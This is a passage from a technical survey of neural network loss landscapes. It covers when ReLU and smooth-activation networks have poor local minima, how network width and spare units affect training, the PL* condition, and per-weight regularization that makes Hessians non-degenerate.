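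Rescaling makes all these minima degenerate, so their Hessians are not positive definite and Ibragimov and colleagues need another test for a local minimum. A critical point is a local minimum if it lies on a smooth $k$-dimensional surface of critical points and its Hessian has exactly $k$ zero eigenvalues, with all the others positive. The loss is then constant along the surface and curves upward in every direction away from it. The three-point example meets this condition with $k=5$.

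| Result | Network | Loss | Target | Loss at the poor minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | One hidden layer, at least 2 ReLU-like units, one output | Squared | No exact linear fit | Best linear fit |
| *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks* | Any depth, hidden layers wider than the output | Differentiable | No exact linear fit | Best linear fit |
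| Christof and Kowalczyk, sloping segment | Any depth, at least 2 units per layer, one output | Differentiable | Not linear | Best linear fit |
| Christof and Kowalczyk, constant segment | Any depth and width, one output | Differentiable | Not constant | Best constant |
| Ibragimov and colleagues | One hidden layer, at least 2 ReLUs, one output | Squared, over a cube | Specially constructed | More than $\delta$ above the infimum |

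None of these theorems shows that training ends at the minima they describe. If the biases start at zero and the data contain an input and its negative, no unit in the first hidden layer can be on for both, so gradient descent doesn't start in the region where every unit is on for every input. The theorems refute the claim that ReLU networks have no poor minima, but leave open the weaker claim that training rarely finds them.

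### Smooth activations

Poor minima are easier to construct when the activation has straight segments, but they also occur without them. Yun and colleagues give a data set with two inputs per example on which networks with two hidden units have a poor minimum for the sigmoid, tanh, arctan and several other activations. The data set is the symmetric three-point example turned upside down and placed on a line in the plane. The global minimum has zero loss, and the poor minimum has the same loss as the linear fit.

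Their proof uses Taylor expansions, but for the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ there is a shorter argument on the original three points. Set both incoming weights to 0, both hidden biases to 1, both output weights to about 0.456 and $c=0$. The output is again $\frac23$ everywhere, with errors $-\frac13$, $\frac23$ and $-\frac13$. After a small change to the weights, let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the output on example $i$. The summed squared error changes by

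$$\sum_i\Delta_i^2+2\sum_i e_i\Delta_i .$$

The errors add up to zero, so constants drop out of the last sum, which becomes

$$\sum_i e_i\Delta_i=\tfrac13\sum_{j=1}^{2}v_j\big[2\sigma(b_j)-\sigma(b_j-w_j)-\sigma(b_j+w_j)\big].$$

The sigmoid is concave for positive inputs, so its value at the midpoint $b_j$ is at least the average of its values at $b_j-w_j$ and $b_j+w_j$. Each bracket is therefore nonnegative, and since the output weights are positive, the error can't decrease.

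Small changes to the parameters can only bend the output downward at the ends, but fitting the data requires bending it upward. An exact fit uses the units $\sigma(x+1)$ and $\sigma(1-x)$ with output weights of about $-12.3$ and $c\approx18.0$. Both output weights have to change sign to get there from the poor minimum.

### The hinge loss

Under the hinge loss $\max(0,1-y\hat y)$, where $y=\pm1$ is the class and $\hat y$ is the output, bowl-shaped minima can't occur inside a region. Laurent and von Brecht derive this from the sum over paths. Within a region, the output is a sum of products that contain at most one weight from each layer. Each example contributes either zero or $1-y\hat y$ to the loss, so the loss is also a sum of such products. Apart from constant terms, it is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in the weights of any one layer while the others stay fixed. No weight appears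 squared, so every diagonal entry of the Hessian is zero and its eigenvalues sum to zero. Unless the Hessian is zero, it has both a positive and a negative eigenvalue.

A function is harmonic if its unmixed second derivatives add up to zero everywhere. By the maximum principle, a harmonic function can't have a local minimum inside a region unless it is constant there. The Hessian at a minimum is therefore either zero or undefined.

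With a single example of input 1 and class 1, the two-weight ReLU network has the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-v\max(0,w))$. When $w>0$, the loss is $1-vw$ if $vw<1$, with Hessian eigenvalues $1$ and $-1$, and zero if $vw>1$. When $w<0$, the loss is always 1, which gives the same plateau of poor minima as under the squared loss.

Laurent and von Brecht fully describe the poor minima for one hidden layer and two classes that a linear function can separate. Because many of these points lie on boundaries, they use Clarke's broader definition of a critical point, which requires only that some weighted average of the gradients in the adjacent regions is zero. For leaky ReLUs, every critical point of this kind is a global minimum unless all the output weights are zero. If the two classes also have equal total weight in the loss, every local minimum is global.

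Networks with ordinary ReLUs can have poor local minima, which all have the same cause. At any critical point, an example with positive loss activates none of the hidden units that have nonzero output weights. For example, suppose the inputs $1$ and $-1$ belong to the classes $1$ and $-1$, and all hidden units are off for both. The network then outputs only its bias $c$, and the average loss is $\frac12(1-c)+\frac12(1+c)=1$ for any $c$ between $-1$ and $1$. Small changes to the weights can't switch a unit on, so the loss stays at 1.

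This is consistent with the poor minima that Yun and colleagues found for leaky ReLUs, because the assumptions don't overlap. Yun and colleagues use the squared loss and exclude data that a linear function fits exactly, while Laurent and von Brecht use the hinge loss and require data that a linear function classifies correctly. On such data, a network that reproduces the best linear classifier already has zero loss. The simple description also fails with three or more classes, where an example can activate hidden units and still have positive loss at a critical point.

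### Poor minima that training finds

The minima in the existence theorems perform no better than a linear function or a constant. The six-unit minimum that Safran and Shamir found is better, and in larger networks gradient descent often reaches minima of this kind. Their general loss compares a network of $n$ units with a "teacher" network of $k$ units, which produces the targets:

$$L(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\tfrac12\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,w_i^{\top}x)-\sum_{i=1}^k\max(0,v_i^{\top}x)\Big)^2 .$$

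As in the six-unit case, the inputs $x$ have independent standard normal entries and the output weights are fixed at 1. The teacher's weight vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. When $n=k$, the loss is zero if the trained network's weight vectors match the teacher's in any order. This looks like a favourable case, since the targets have no noise, the loss is averaged over the whole input distribution, and the network has enough units to match the teacher.

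Averaging over the inputs leaves an explicit formula. For vectors $w$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,w^{\top}x)\max(0,v^{\top}x)\big]=\frac{\|w\|\,\|v\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

and expanding the square turns the loss into a sum of such terms. Safran and Shamir could therefore calculate the gradient and Hessian without sampling.

They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each size up to 20 units. The table shows some of their results for $n=k$. The last column compares the average loss at the poor minima with the loss of the best affine function, about $0.045k$ for this teacher.

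| Units | Runs that ended at a poor minimum | Average smallest eigenvalue | Average loss | Loss relative to best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.0047 | 0.025 | 9% |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.021 | 6% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.030 | 0.022 | 5% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.038 | 0.024 | 4% |
| 20 | 94% | 0.038 | 0.033 | 4% |

Every run seemed to reach the global minimum with fewer than six units, but almost none did with 20. This contradicts a simple reading of the spin-glass argument, in which larger networks are less likely to give a poor result. But the poor minima are far better than a linear fit, and they don't get worse relative to that fit as the network grows. Giving the network one or two more hidden units than the teacher also made these minima much rarer in the experiments.

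The three runs that failed with six units ended at the same point, up to the order of the units. Five of the trained vectors nearly match five of the teacher's. Each has a component of about 0.99 along its own teacher vector and one of 0.31 along the sixth. The remaining trained vector has a component of $-0.60$ along the sixth teacher vector, so it points away from the vector it should match, and the other five units partly compensate for this.

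Gradient descent stops only near a critical point, so these runs alone don't prove that a local minimum exists. Safran and Shamir close the gap with a Taylor expansion. Suppose that at the final weights $W$ the gradient has length at most $\epsilon$, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $\mu>0$, and the third derivatives along any direction are at most $B$ nearby. At distance $t$ from $W$, the loss is then at least

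$$L(W)-\epsilon t+\tfrac{\mu}{2}t^2-\tfrac{B}{6}t^3 .$$

If $\epsilon$ is small enough, this exceeds $L(W)$ at a distance slightly larger than $2\epsilon/\mu$. The loss is therefore higher everywhere on a small sphere around $W$ than at $W$ itself, so the lowest point in the ball it encloses lies strictly inside and is a local minimum. A bound on how fast the loss can change shows that the loss at this minimum is still well above zero. Safran and Shamir checked the inequalities by computer in exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors. This proves that poor minima exist for every $n=k$ from 6 to 20.

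The positive definite Hessian thus certifies that these points are poor minima, and it also makes them robust. After a small enough change to the loss, the loss everywhere on the sphere is still higher than at its centre, so a local minimum remains inside. In high dimensions, suitably scaled random vectors are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length, so, apart from rotation and scale, replacing the ideal teacher with a random one changes the loss only slightly. Safran and Shamir conclude that poor minima exist for all but a fraction of such teachers, and that this fraction shrinks exponentially as the input dimension grows.

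The Hessian can be positive definite only because the output weights are fixed, which prevents rescaling. If the output weights were also trained, the points would still be poor local minima with the same loss. For an output weight $a_i$ close to 1, $a_i\max(0,w_i^{\top}x)=\max(0,(a_iw_i)^{\top}x)$, so small changes to the output weights only produce functions that small changes to the $w_i$ could already produce. The six-unit network would have 42 weights instead of 36, and the minimum would be degenerate because its Hessian would have six zero eigenvalues.

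## Whether width removes poor minima

The poor minima that Safran and Shamir found by gradient descent became much rarer when the network had one or two hidden units more than its teacher. Wider networks are generally easier to train, and theorists have tried to explain this by proving one of four statements about them:

- The loss has no poor local minima.
- Most activation patterns contain no poor local minima.
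- From any starting point, or one arbitrarily close to it, a path leads to a global minimum without ever going uphill.
- Gradient descent from random weights reaches zero loss.

For the usual activation functions, the statement about all local minima is false at every width. The other three statements hold for sufficiently wide networks, but under quite different conditions.

### Why independent gradients force zero loss

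For a network with one output, $P$ weights and $N$ training examples, let $e$ be the vector of the $N$ errors and $J$ the $N\times P$ matrix whose $i$-th row holds the derivatives of the output on example $i$ with respect to the weights. The gradient of the squared loss is $J^{\top}e$, so $J^{\top}e=0$ at a critical point. If $J$ has rank $N$, its rows are linearly independent and the only solution is $e=0$, so the critical point is a global minimum with zero loss. Rank $N$ requires at least $N$ weights, but not $N$ hidden units.

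Most of the positive theorems about width show that $J$ has rank $N$ on some large set of weights. For ReLU networks that set can't include all weights, because large biases can keep all the units on for every example. The output is then a linear function of the $d$ inputs plus a constant, so $J$ has rank at most $d+1$. Extra units add columns to $J$ but don't raise this limit. The poor minima at the best linear fit therefore remain, and width can only make such regions a smaller part of weight space.

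### A layer as wide as the training set

In *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, Nguyen and Hein (2017) studied deep networks with at least $N-1$ units in one hidden layer. The activation must be strictly increasing, not grow too fast, and be analytic, meaning a power series represents it near every point. The sigmoid, tanh and softplus (a smoothed ReLU) meet these conditions.

An example's features are the wide layer's outputs on that example. For almost all weights, the $N$ feature vectors, each extended by a 1 for the bias, are linearly independent, because determinants formed from them are analytic functions of the weights, and an analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. Independence for almost all weights isn't guaranteed with a ReLU layer, since all its units can be off throughout a region of weight space.

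At a critical point with independent features, the gradient for the next layer is zero, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to that layer's inputs must all be zero. If the later weight matrices have full column rank, these derivatives are also zero at every later layer, including the output, so the errors are zero. The rank condition means that the network can't widen again after the layer that follows the wide one.

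For critical points with dependent features, Nguyen and Hein use the Hessian instead. They assume that the Hessian block for the layer after the wide one, possibly together with some later layers, has no zero eigenvalue. By the implicit function theorem, a slight change to the lower weights then shifts the critical point only slightly. Some of these changes make the features independent, so critical points with zero loss lie arbitrarily close to the original one, which must then have zero loss too. As a corollary, every non-degenerate local minimum with full-rank later matrices is global.

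These assumptions can rarely hold, because with $K$ outputs the Hessian at zero loss has rank at most $NK$, and so does any block of it. If the wide layer has $n$ units, each unit in the next layer has $n+1$ incoming weights, counting its bias, and the rank condition requires at least $K$ such units. The block therefore has at least $(n+1)K$ rows, so it must be singular when $n\ge N$. The theorem can apply only when $n=N-1$. The corollary applies to no point, because the weights below the wide layer add further rows. It therefore proves only that these networks have no non-degenerate local minima, good or poor, with full-rank later matrices. This excludes the bowl-shaped poor minima that small networks can have.

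The more useful part of the theorem doesn't need the Hessian. It shows that poor minima can occur only where the features are dependent or a later weight matrix has low rank, and the set of such weights has zero volume. This adds little reassurance, since the critical points of any non-constant analytic loss have zero volume anyway. Nguyen and Hein conjectured that all local minima of these networks are global. They reasoned that every neighbourhood contains full-rank weights, whose added flexibility could allow a lower loss.

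### Poor minima at any width

Yu and Chen claimed to prove in 1995 that a sigmoid network with one hidden layer has no poor local minima if it has at least as many hidden units as examples. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, showed that the claim is false.

Adding hidden units does not remove the poor local minimum in the sigmoid example with targets 1, 0 and 1 at the inputs $-1$, 0 and 1. A network with three hidden units and no output constant outputs $\frac23$ everywhere if each unit has an incoming weight of 0, a bias of 1 and an output weight of about 0.304. The inequality that proved this point to be a local minimum for two units has one term per unit, and each term is nonnegative as long as the unit's output weight is positive. The inequality therefore holds for any number of units, even though three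 are enough to fit the data exactly.

All three examples have the same features at this point, so it belongs to Nguyen and Hein's exceptional set. Nearby weights give linearly independent features, but fitting the data exactly with them requires very large output weights. For example, if two of the units have incoming weights of $0.01$ and $-0.01$, an exact fit requires output weights of about $-110{,}000$ for each of these two and $220{,}000$ for the third.

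This also shows where the older proof has a gap. Golikov (2019), in *An essay on optimization mystery of deep learning*, presents the argument as follows. A slight change to the incoming weights makes the features independent. The loss is then convex in the output weights, and gradient descent on those weights alone reaches zero loss. The path leaves the neighbourhood of the original point, so that point can't have been a local minimum. But the slight change may first raise the loss, and the path may leave the neighbourhood before the loss falls back to its old level. In the example, the change raises the summed squared error by about four millionths. On the straight line to the exact fit, the error returns to its old value only after a distance of about 0.74, where the output weights of the two changed units reach zero. Making the change to the incoming weights smaller barely alters that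 distance. Golikov accepted the 1995 result for shallow networks but suspected that degenerate poor minima could exist in deep ones.

Ding and colleagues prove much more than a single counterexample:

| Activation | Network | Training data for which poor minima exist |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and curved near some point | Any depth, at least 2 units in the last hidden layer | Almost all inputs with $N>\frac12d^2+\frac32d$, special targets |
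| Sigmoid | One input, one hidden layer with at least $N$ units | Almost all inputs with $N>5$, a set of targets with positive volume |
| Straight on some segment, including ReLU | All hidden layers wider than the input | Any that the network can fit exactly but a linear function can't |

The restriction to special targets matters in the example, where the best straight line through the targets has to be level. Otherwise an incoming weight of zero isn't a critical point. The condition on $N$ also excludes some familiar data, such as MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. With MNIST's 784 inputs, the condition requires more than 308,504 examples.

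Ding and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer and suitable activations have no poor minima when there are only one or two data points. They first conjectured that this also holds for larger data sets, and found the counterexamples when their proof failed for three data points and three units. The sigmoid example suggests why three points matter, since small weight changes can add any constant and any slope to the output, which is enough to fit two points. Ding and colleagues conclude only that the absence of poor minima may not be why wide networks are easy to train, not that these networks are hard to train.

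### Most activation patterns

For leaky ReLUs, Soudry and Carmon's *No bad local minima* (2016) requires far fewer units. Its theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and one output, and requires only that the first layer have at least $N$ weights, so a width of $N/d$ is enough. For MNIST, that is 77 units, compared with 59,999 for Nguyen and Hein. The training error is then zero at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable, for almost every set of training inputs.

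To prove the theorem, Soudry and Carmon modify the network by multiplying each hidden unit's output on each example by its own random factor. This resembles dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, except that the factors stay fixed and have a continuous distribution. Without the factors, the theorem would contradict the result of Yun and colleagues, whose poor minima keep all the leaky ReLUs on. With them, every example passes through a slightly different network, so the outputs no longer follow a single linear function and $J$ has rank $N$. Soudry and Carmon describe the noise as purely a proof strategy and don't expect dropout to lower the training error in practice.

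They also treat deeper networks, where the product of the last two hidden widths must be at least $N$. If one perturbs the weights at random and then freezes all but the last two layers, every differentiable local minimum in the unfrozen weights has zero error.

Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, dropped the noise and counted activation patterns instead. They get their most complete result for networks with a single input and one hidden layer with biases. As its input increases, each unit switches on or off at most once, so $N$ distinct examples allow $2N$ patterns per unit. If the width is at least

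$$2N\log\frac N\epsilon ,$$

all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the possible patterns are free of poor local minima, including those on the boundaries between regions. The proof treats the units as random draws and asks when they have collected enough different switching points to give $J$ rank $N$, like someone collecting a full set of coupons.

For the three points with targets 1, 0 and 1, each unit has six possible patterns, so a network with $m$ units and an output constant has $6^m$. $J$ has rank below 3 only if all the units that are ever on share one pattern, and that pattern is "on for all three inputs", "on only for $-1$" or "on only for $1$". Of the network's $6^m$ patterns, $3\cdot2^m-2$ meet this condition, and each of them contains poor minima.

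| Hidden units | Patterns with poor minima | All patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 36 | 28% |
| 5 | 94 | 7,776 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 3,070 | 60,466,176 | 0.005% |

So the number of bad patterns grows with width, but their share falls toward zero. The general bound is conservative here, since it requires 66 units to guarantee the share that ten units already achieve.

For networks with more than one input, Karhadkar and colleagues prove that a width of about $N/d$, plus a logarithmic term, makes all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the $2^{Nm}$ conceivable patterns good. This result is weaker than it looks when there are more examples than inputs, because most of these patterns then can't occur. For ten examples in two dimensions and no biases, a unit can realize only 20 of its 1,024 conceivable patterns. With ten units, the possible patterns make up a fraction of about $10^{-17}$, so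 they could all be among the exceptions. The theorem is informative when $d\ge N$ and the examples are in general position, because every pattern can then occur.

A separate theorem uses volume instead of counts and holds for any number of inputs $d$. If the examples are sufficiently separated, normally distributed random weights give $J$ rank $N$ with high probability at a width proportional to $N/d$, again plus a logarithmic term. This is consistent with experiments on random data with 100 random networks per setting, in which the necessary width grew linearly with $N$, more slowly for larger $d$, and stayed constant when $d$ grew in proportion to $N$.

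A region without poor minima may contain no minima at all, and gradient descent may pass through it into another region. Karhadkar and colleagues also prove that, for one-dimensional inputs, most regions contain global minima if the numbers of positive and negative output weights are each at least $2N\log(2N/\epsilon)$.

### Level paths out of poor minima

It can be possible to leave a poor local minimum without increasing the loss. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, define a spurious valley as a connected component, containing no global minimum, of the set of parameters where the loss is at most some value $c$. On any continuous path out of a spurious valley, the loss must rise above $c$. They prove that networks with one hidden layer of at least $N$ units have no spurious valleys, for any continuous activation and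 any convex loss.

The idea is to construct a path along which the loss never rises. If the hidden units' features span everything that units of this kind can produce on the data, moving the output weights in a straight line to their best values never raises a convex loss. Otherwise there are more units than independent features, so one unit's feature is a linear combination of the others'. One can gradually transfer that unit's output weight to the others without changing any prediction. The unit then no longer affects the output, so its incoming weights can change freely until it supplies a new independent feature. Repeating this eventually gives features that span the full space, and the output weights can then move to their best values.

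The poor minimum of the two-unit ReLU network with all units on has such an exit, with the output constant $c$ taking the place of the third unit. On the three inputs, the units $\max(0,x+2)$ and $\max(0,2-x)$ add up to 4, so one can lower both output weights from $\frac16$ to 0 while raising $c$ to $\frac23$ without changing the output. The units can then change to $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, which doesn't affect the output because their output weights are 0. Raising these weights to 1 while lowering $c$ to 0 shrinks all three errors together until the fit is exact. The loss is constant along the first part of the path, so gradient descent, which stops where the gradient is zero, wouldn't follow it.

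Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to deep networks with sigmoid-like activations, one output and the squared loss. If one hidden layer has more units than there are examples and no later layer is wider than the one before it, then arbitrarily close to any weights there is a point from which a path leads to a global minimum without the loss ever increasing. Every poor minimum then belongs to what they call a non-attracting region, a connected set of equally poor minima with a point on its boundary from which the loss can be lowered.

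They also prove that such regions exist in deep networks of this width, which disproves Nguyen and Hein's conjecture. Their construction starts from a small network at an isolated poor minimum and replaces a hidden unit with two copies, splitting its outgoing weights between them in the proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Under a condition on the curvature of the activation, the result is a local minimum for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and a saddle for $\lambda$ outside that range. The network computes the same function for all $\lambda$, so moving $\lambda$ out of that range leads out of the region without changing the loss.

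The sigmoid counterexample has the same structure. Changing its output weights from 0.304 each to $-0.1$, 0.506 and 0.506 leaves the output at $\frac23$. Giving the unit with the negative output weight a small incoming weight, and adjusting the other incoming weights slightly to keep the slope at zero, then bends the output upward at both ends and lowers the loss.

Petzka and Sminchisescu note that these minima are very degenerate and that a properly initialized network is unlikely to end up in one. They also expect the noise in stochastic gradient descent to move the network out of such a region eventually. In the deeper layers, copying units seems to produce saddles far more often than minima.

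Venturi and colleagues also have a negative result. For any width and at least two input dimensions, and for activations including the ReLU and the sigmoid, some data distribution gives the squared loss a spurious valley from which every path to a global minimum must climb by an arbitrarily large amount. This is compatible with their positive result because that one chooses the width after fixing the data, whereas here the data distribution is chosen after the width. For a network with $m$ units, a distribution with more than $m$ distinct inputs can produce such a valley. The valleys have positive volume, so some random initializations would land in them.

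Poor minima appear to be shallow on typical data. Venturi and colleagues prove that, for ReLU-like activations and random incoming weights, a path along which the loss never increases leads to within $\lambda$ of the lowest possible loss with probability $1-\delta$, if the width is at least of order $\frac1\lambda\log\frac1{\lambda\delta}$. Halving $\lambda$ in this bound requires a little more than twice as many units. The path changes only the output weights, and Venturi and colleagues expect ordinary training to need fewer units because it also adjusts the incoming weights.

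### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Even a path that always goes downhill doesn't guarantee that gradient descent converges in reasonable time. In convex optimization, the curvature provides that guarantee. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that overparameterized networks need a different condition, because their loss is generally not convex even close to a global minimum.

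The two-weight loss $\frac12(1-vw)^2$ shows why. The determinant of its Hessian is

$$v^2w^2-(2vw-1)^2=(1-vw)(3vw-1),$$

which is negative wherever $vw$ is slightly above 1. Every neighbourhood of a global minimum contains such points, so the loss isn't convex in any of them. The general reason is that a convex function has a convex set of minima, and a curved valley floor isn't convex. *Fit without fear* (2021) draws the same conclusion, that convexity can't be the basis for analysing overparameterized systems, "even locally".

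The alternative is a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which Liu and colleagues call PL\*. A nonnegative loss satisfies it on a set of weights if, for some $\mu>0$,

$$\|\nabla L(W)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,L(W)$$

everywhere in the set. The gradient can then be small only where the loss is small, so every critical point in the set has zero loss. The original condition has $L$ minus its minimum on the right side. PL\* assumes that the minimum is zero, so one can check it at each point without knowing anything about the rest of the surface.

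For the squared loss, $\|\nabla L\|^2=e^{\top}JJ^{\top}e\ge 2\lambda_{\min}L$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the $N\times N$ matrix $JJ^{\top}$, called the tangent kernel. PL\* is thus a quantitative form of the requirement that $J$ have rank $N$. It also replaces the requirement that the Hessian be positive definite. At zero loss the Hessian is $J^{\top}J$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $JJ^{\top}$, so under PL\* the loss curves upward at no less than a fixed rate in $N$ directions and can be flat in the other $P-N$.

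Where PL\* holds, gradient descent with infinitely small steps reduces the loss at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2\ge\mu L$, so the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$. The square root of the loss falls by at least $\frac{\sqrt\mu}{2}$ per unit of distance travelled, so the path's length is at most $2\sqrt{L(W_0)/\mu}$, where $W_0$ is the starting point. If PL\* holds in a ball of that radius around $W_0$, the path ends at a global minimum inside the ball. For gradient descent with finite steps, Liu and colleagues use a radius of order $1/\mu$.

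In the two-weight network, $JJ^{\top}$ is the single number $v^2+w^2$, so PL\* fails only near the saddle at the origin. Suppose gradient descent starts at $(2,0)$, where the loss is $\frac12$. In the ball of radius 1 around this point, $v$ is at least 1, so PL\* holds there with $\mu=2$, and the path has length at most $2\sqrt{0.5/2}=1$. We can therefore conclude from information about the ball alone that gradient descent reaches zero loss inside it. It ends near $(2.06,\,0.49)$.

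With $P$ weights, a count of parameters and equations suggests that the points where $JJ^{\top}$ is singular form a set of dimension $N-1$. For $P=2$ and $N=1$ these are isolated points, like the origin here. Liu and colleagues conclude that PL\* should hold in most of weight space, and in more of it as $P$ grows. The count is a heuristic for smooth activations. In ReLU networks the singular set includes whole regions, such as those where all units are on.

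### Gradient descent from random weights

To prove a theorem about training from PL\*, one has to show that it holds around the starting point. Liu and colleagues use the fact that the tangent kernel of a very wide smooth network with a linear output layer hardly changes within a ball around random initial weights. Its smallest eigenvalue changes by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$ for width $m$. If that eigenvalue is positive at the start, it stays positive along the entire training path when the network is wide enough.

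Golikov describes an earlier theorem of this type for ReLUs, by Du and co-authors. The network has one hidden layer and is divided by $\sqrt m$, with incoming weights drawn from a normal distribution and output weights fixed at random signs. The inputs have length one, and no two are parallel. An entry of the tangent kernel is then the inner product of two inputs, multiplied by the fraction of hidden units that are on for both. For large $m$ this matrix starts close to its average, whose smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ is positive. During training each unit's weights move so little that few units switch, and the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$. With probability $1-\delta$ the loss then falls to zero at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t}$, provided that the width is at least of order

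$$\frac{N^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}.$$

This is the most useful of the four conclusions because it concerns what training does, and it holds for ReLU networks that may have poor minima elsewhere. It also requires by far the greatest width. For 1,000 examples, $N^6$ is $10^{18}$. Ding and colleagues consider such widths impractical. They add that the weights of such wide networks stay so close to their starting values that the networks train almost like linear models, which practical networks don't appear to do. Golikov trained a small convolutional network on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images at several widths, all far below $N^6$. Stochastic gradient descent fitted the training data, and wider versions needed fewer steps.

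| Result | Conclusion | Width | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Hein | Critical points with independent features and full-rank later matrices are global | One layer, $N-1$ | Analytic, increasing |
| Ding and colleagues | Poor minima exist | Any from 2 up for smooth activations, wider than the input for ReLUs | Nearly all nonlinear ones |
| Soudry and Carmon | Differentiable local minima are global | $N/d$ | Leaky ReLU with random factors |
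| Karhadkar and colleagues | All but a fraction $\epsilon$ of patterns have no poor minima | $2N\log(N/\epsilon)$, one input | ReLU |
| Venturi and colleagues | No spurious valleys | $N$ | Continuous |
| Petzka and Sminchisescu | Every poor minimum has a level exit | One layer above $N$, no widening after it | Sigmoid-like |
| Du and co-authors | Gradient descent reaches zero loss | Order $N^6$ | ReLU |

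### The effect of one or two spare units

All these widths depend on the number of examples, but much less extra width can help when the targets come from a small teacher network. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli examined this in more detail in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (April 2026). They used the same setup as Safran and Shamir and called the trained network the student.

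Because the inputs are normally distributed, the loss depends only on the inner products of the student's and the teacher's weight vectors. Huang and colleagues derived exact equations for how these inner products change under gradient descent. The equations don't involve the number of inputs, so they describe networks with arbitrarily many inputs. The researchers solved them numerically from 10,000 random starting points for a teacher with 17 units.

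When the student also had 17 units, the final losses clustered at a few separate values. Each value corresponds to a family of poor minima in which a fixed number of student units point away from the teacher vectors they should match. The remaining units adjust to compensate, which holds the misdirected units in place. Safran and Shamir's six-unit minimum fits the description of the family with one misdirected unit.

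| Units pointing the wrong way | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One spare unit raised the share of successful runs from 13% to 59%, and two raised it to nearly 100%. The result for two spare units is uncertain, because another table in the same paper reports only 77.50% for plain gradient descent with 19 units. Training the output weights as well gave 13.24%, 67.91% and 99.48% for the three widths. The rows for 18 units leave about 19% of the runs unaccounted for. Spare units still help a great deal in all the reported results.

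Huang and colleagues studied how a spare unit helps by slightly disturbing all the weights at poor minima of the 17-unit student, with and without added inactive units, and then continuing gradient descent. The weights returned to the minimum when no unit was added, but with one added they moved away even after very small disturbances, because the new unit could grow in a direction that lowered the loss.

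The family with one misdirected unit disappeared in the wider networks, and Huang and colleagues found no stable solution of their equations for it. Families with two or more misdirected units persisted in networks with 18 units. The extra unit has nonzero weight in these minima, so they aren't the narrower network's minima with an idle unit added. An analysis that checks whether the narrower network's minima become saddles would miss them.

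## Whether regularization can make the Hessian positive definite

Extra units help gradient descent get past poor minima, but they also add flat directions. To make the Hessian positive definite at the minima, one has to penalize the weights or hold some of them fixed. Whether a penalty works depends on which symmetries of the network it breaks, and ordinary weight decay breaks only some of them.

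### A separate penalty for each weight

In *The loss surface of deep linear networks*, Mehta, Chen, Tang and Hauenstein give every weight $w_j$ its own penalty coefficient:

$$L(W)+\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_jw_j^2 .$$

They prove that for almost every choice of the coefficients (all but a set of zero volume), every critical point of a deep linear network at which no weight is zero is isolated and non-degenerate.

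The proof is short. At a critical point, $\partial L/\partial w_j+\lambda_jw_j=0$ for every $j$. If no weight is zero, we can solve for the coefficients:

$$\lambda_j=-\frac{1}{w_j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}.$$

Each such $W$ is therefore a critical point for exactly one choice of coefficients, which defines a map from weights to coefficients. At a critical point, the derivative of this map is

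$$-\operatorname{diag}(1/w_j)\,\big(\nabla^2L+\operatorname{diag}(\lambda_j)\big),$$

and the second factor is the Hessian of the regularized loss. By Sard's theorem, for almost every choice of coefficients the derivative is invertible at every $W$ that maps to them. The Hessian then has no zero eigenvalue at these points, so it is positive definite at any local minimum among them.

This argument doesn't require the network to be linear. Bottman and colleagues prove that for almost every choice of coefficients the regularized loss is a Morse function, for any architecture with smooth activations and any smooth loss. Their theorem also covers critical points where some weights are zero. With those weights held at zero, the same argument applied to the others leaves at most countably many critical points, all non-degenerate in the nonzero weights. The coefficients of the zero weights don't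 affect the gradient at these points and only add to the diagonal of the Hessian, so almost every choice of them makes the full Hessian invertible.

The theorem excludes ReLU networks because their loss isn't smooth. But the loss is a polynomial within each region of weight space where the activation pattern is fixed. There are finitely many patterns, so for almost every choice of coefficients the theorem's conclusion holds inside all the regions. This argument doesn't cover the boundaries between regions, and a penalty pushes some critical points onto them. If a unit is off for every example, the training error doesn't depend on its incoming weights, so the penalty drives them to zero. The unit's input is then exactly zero, which puts the critical point on a boundary.

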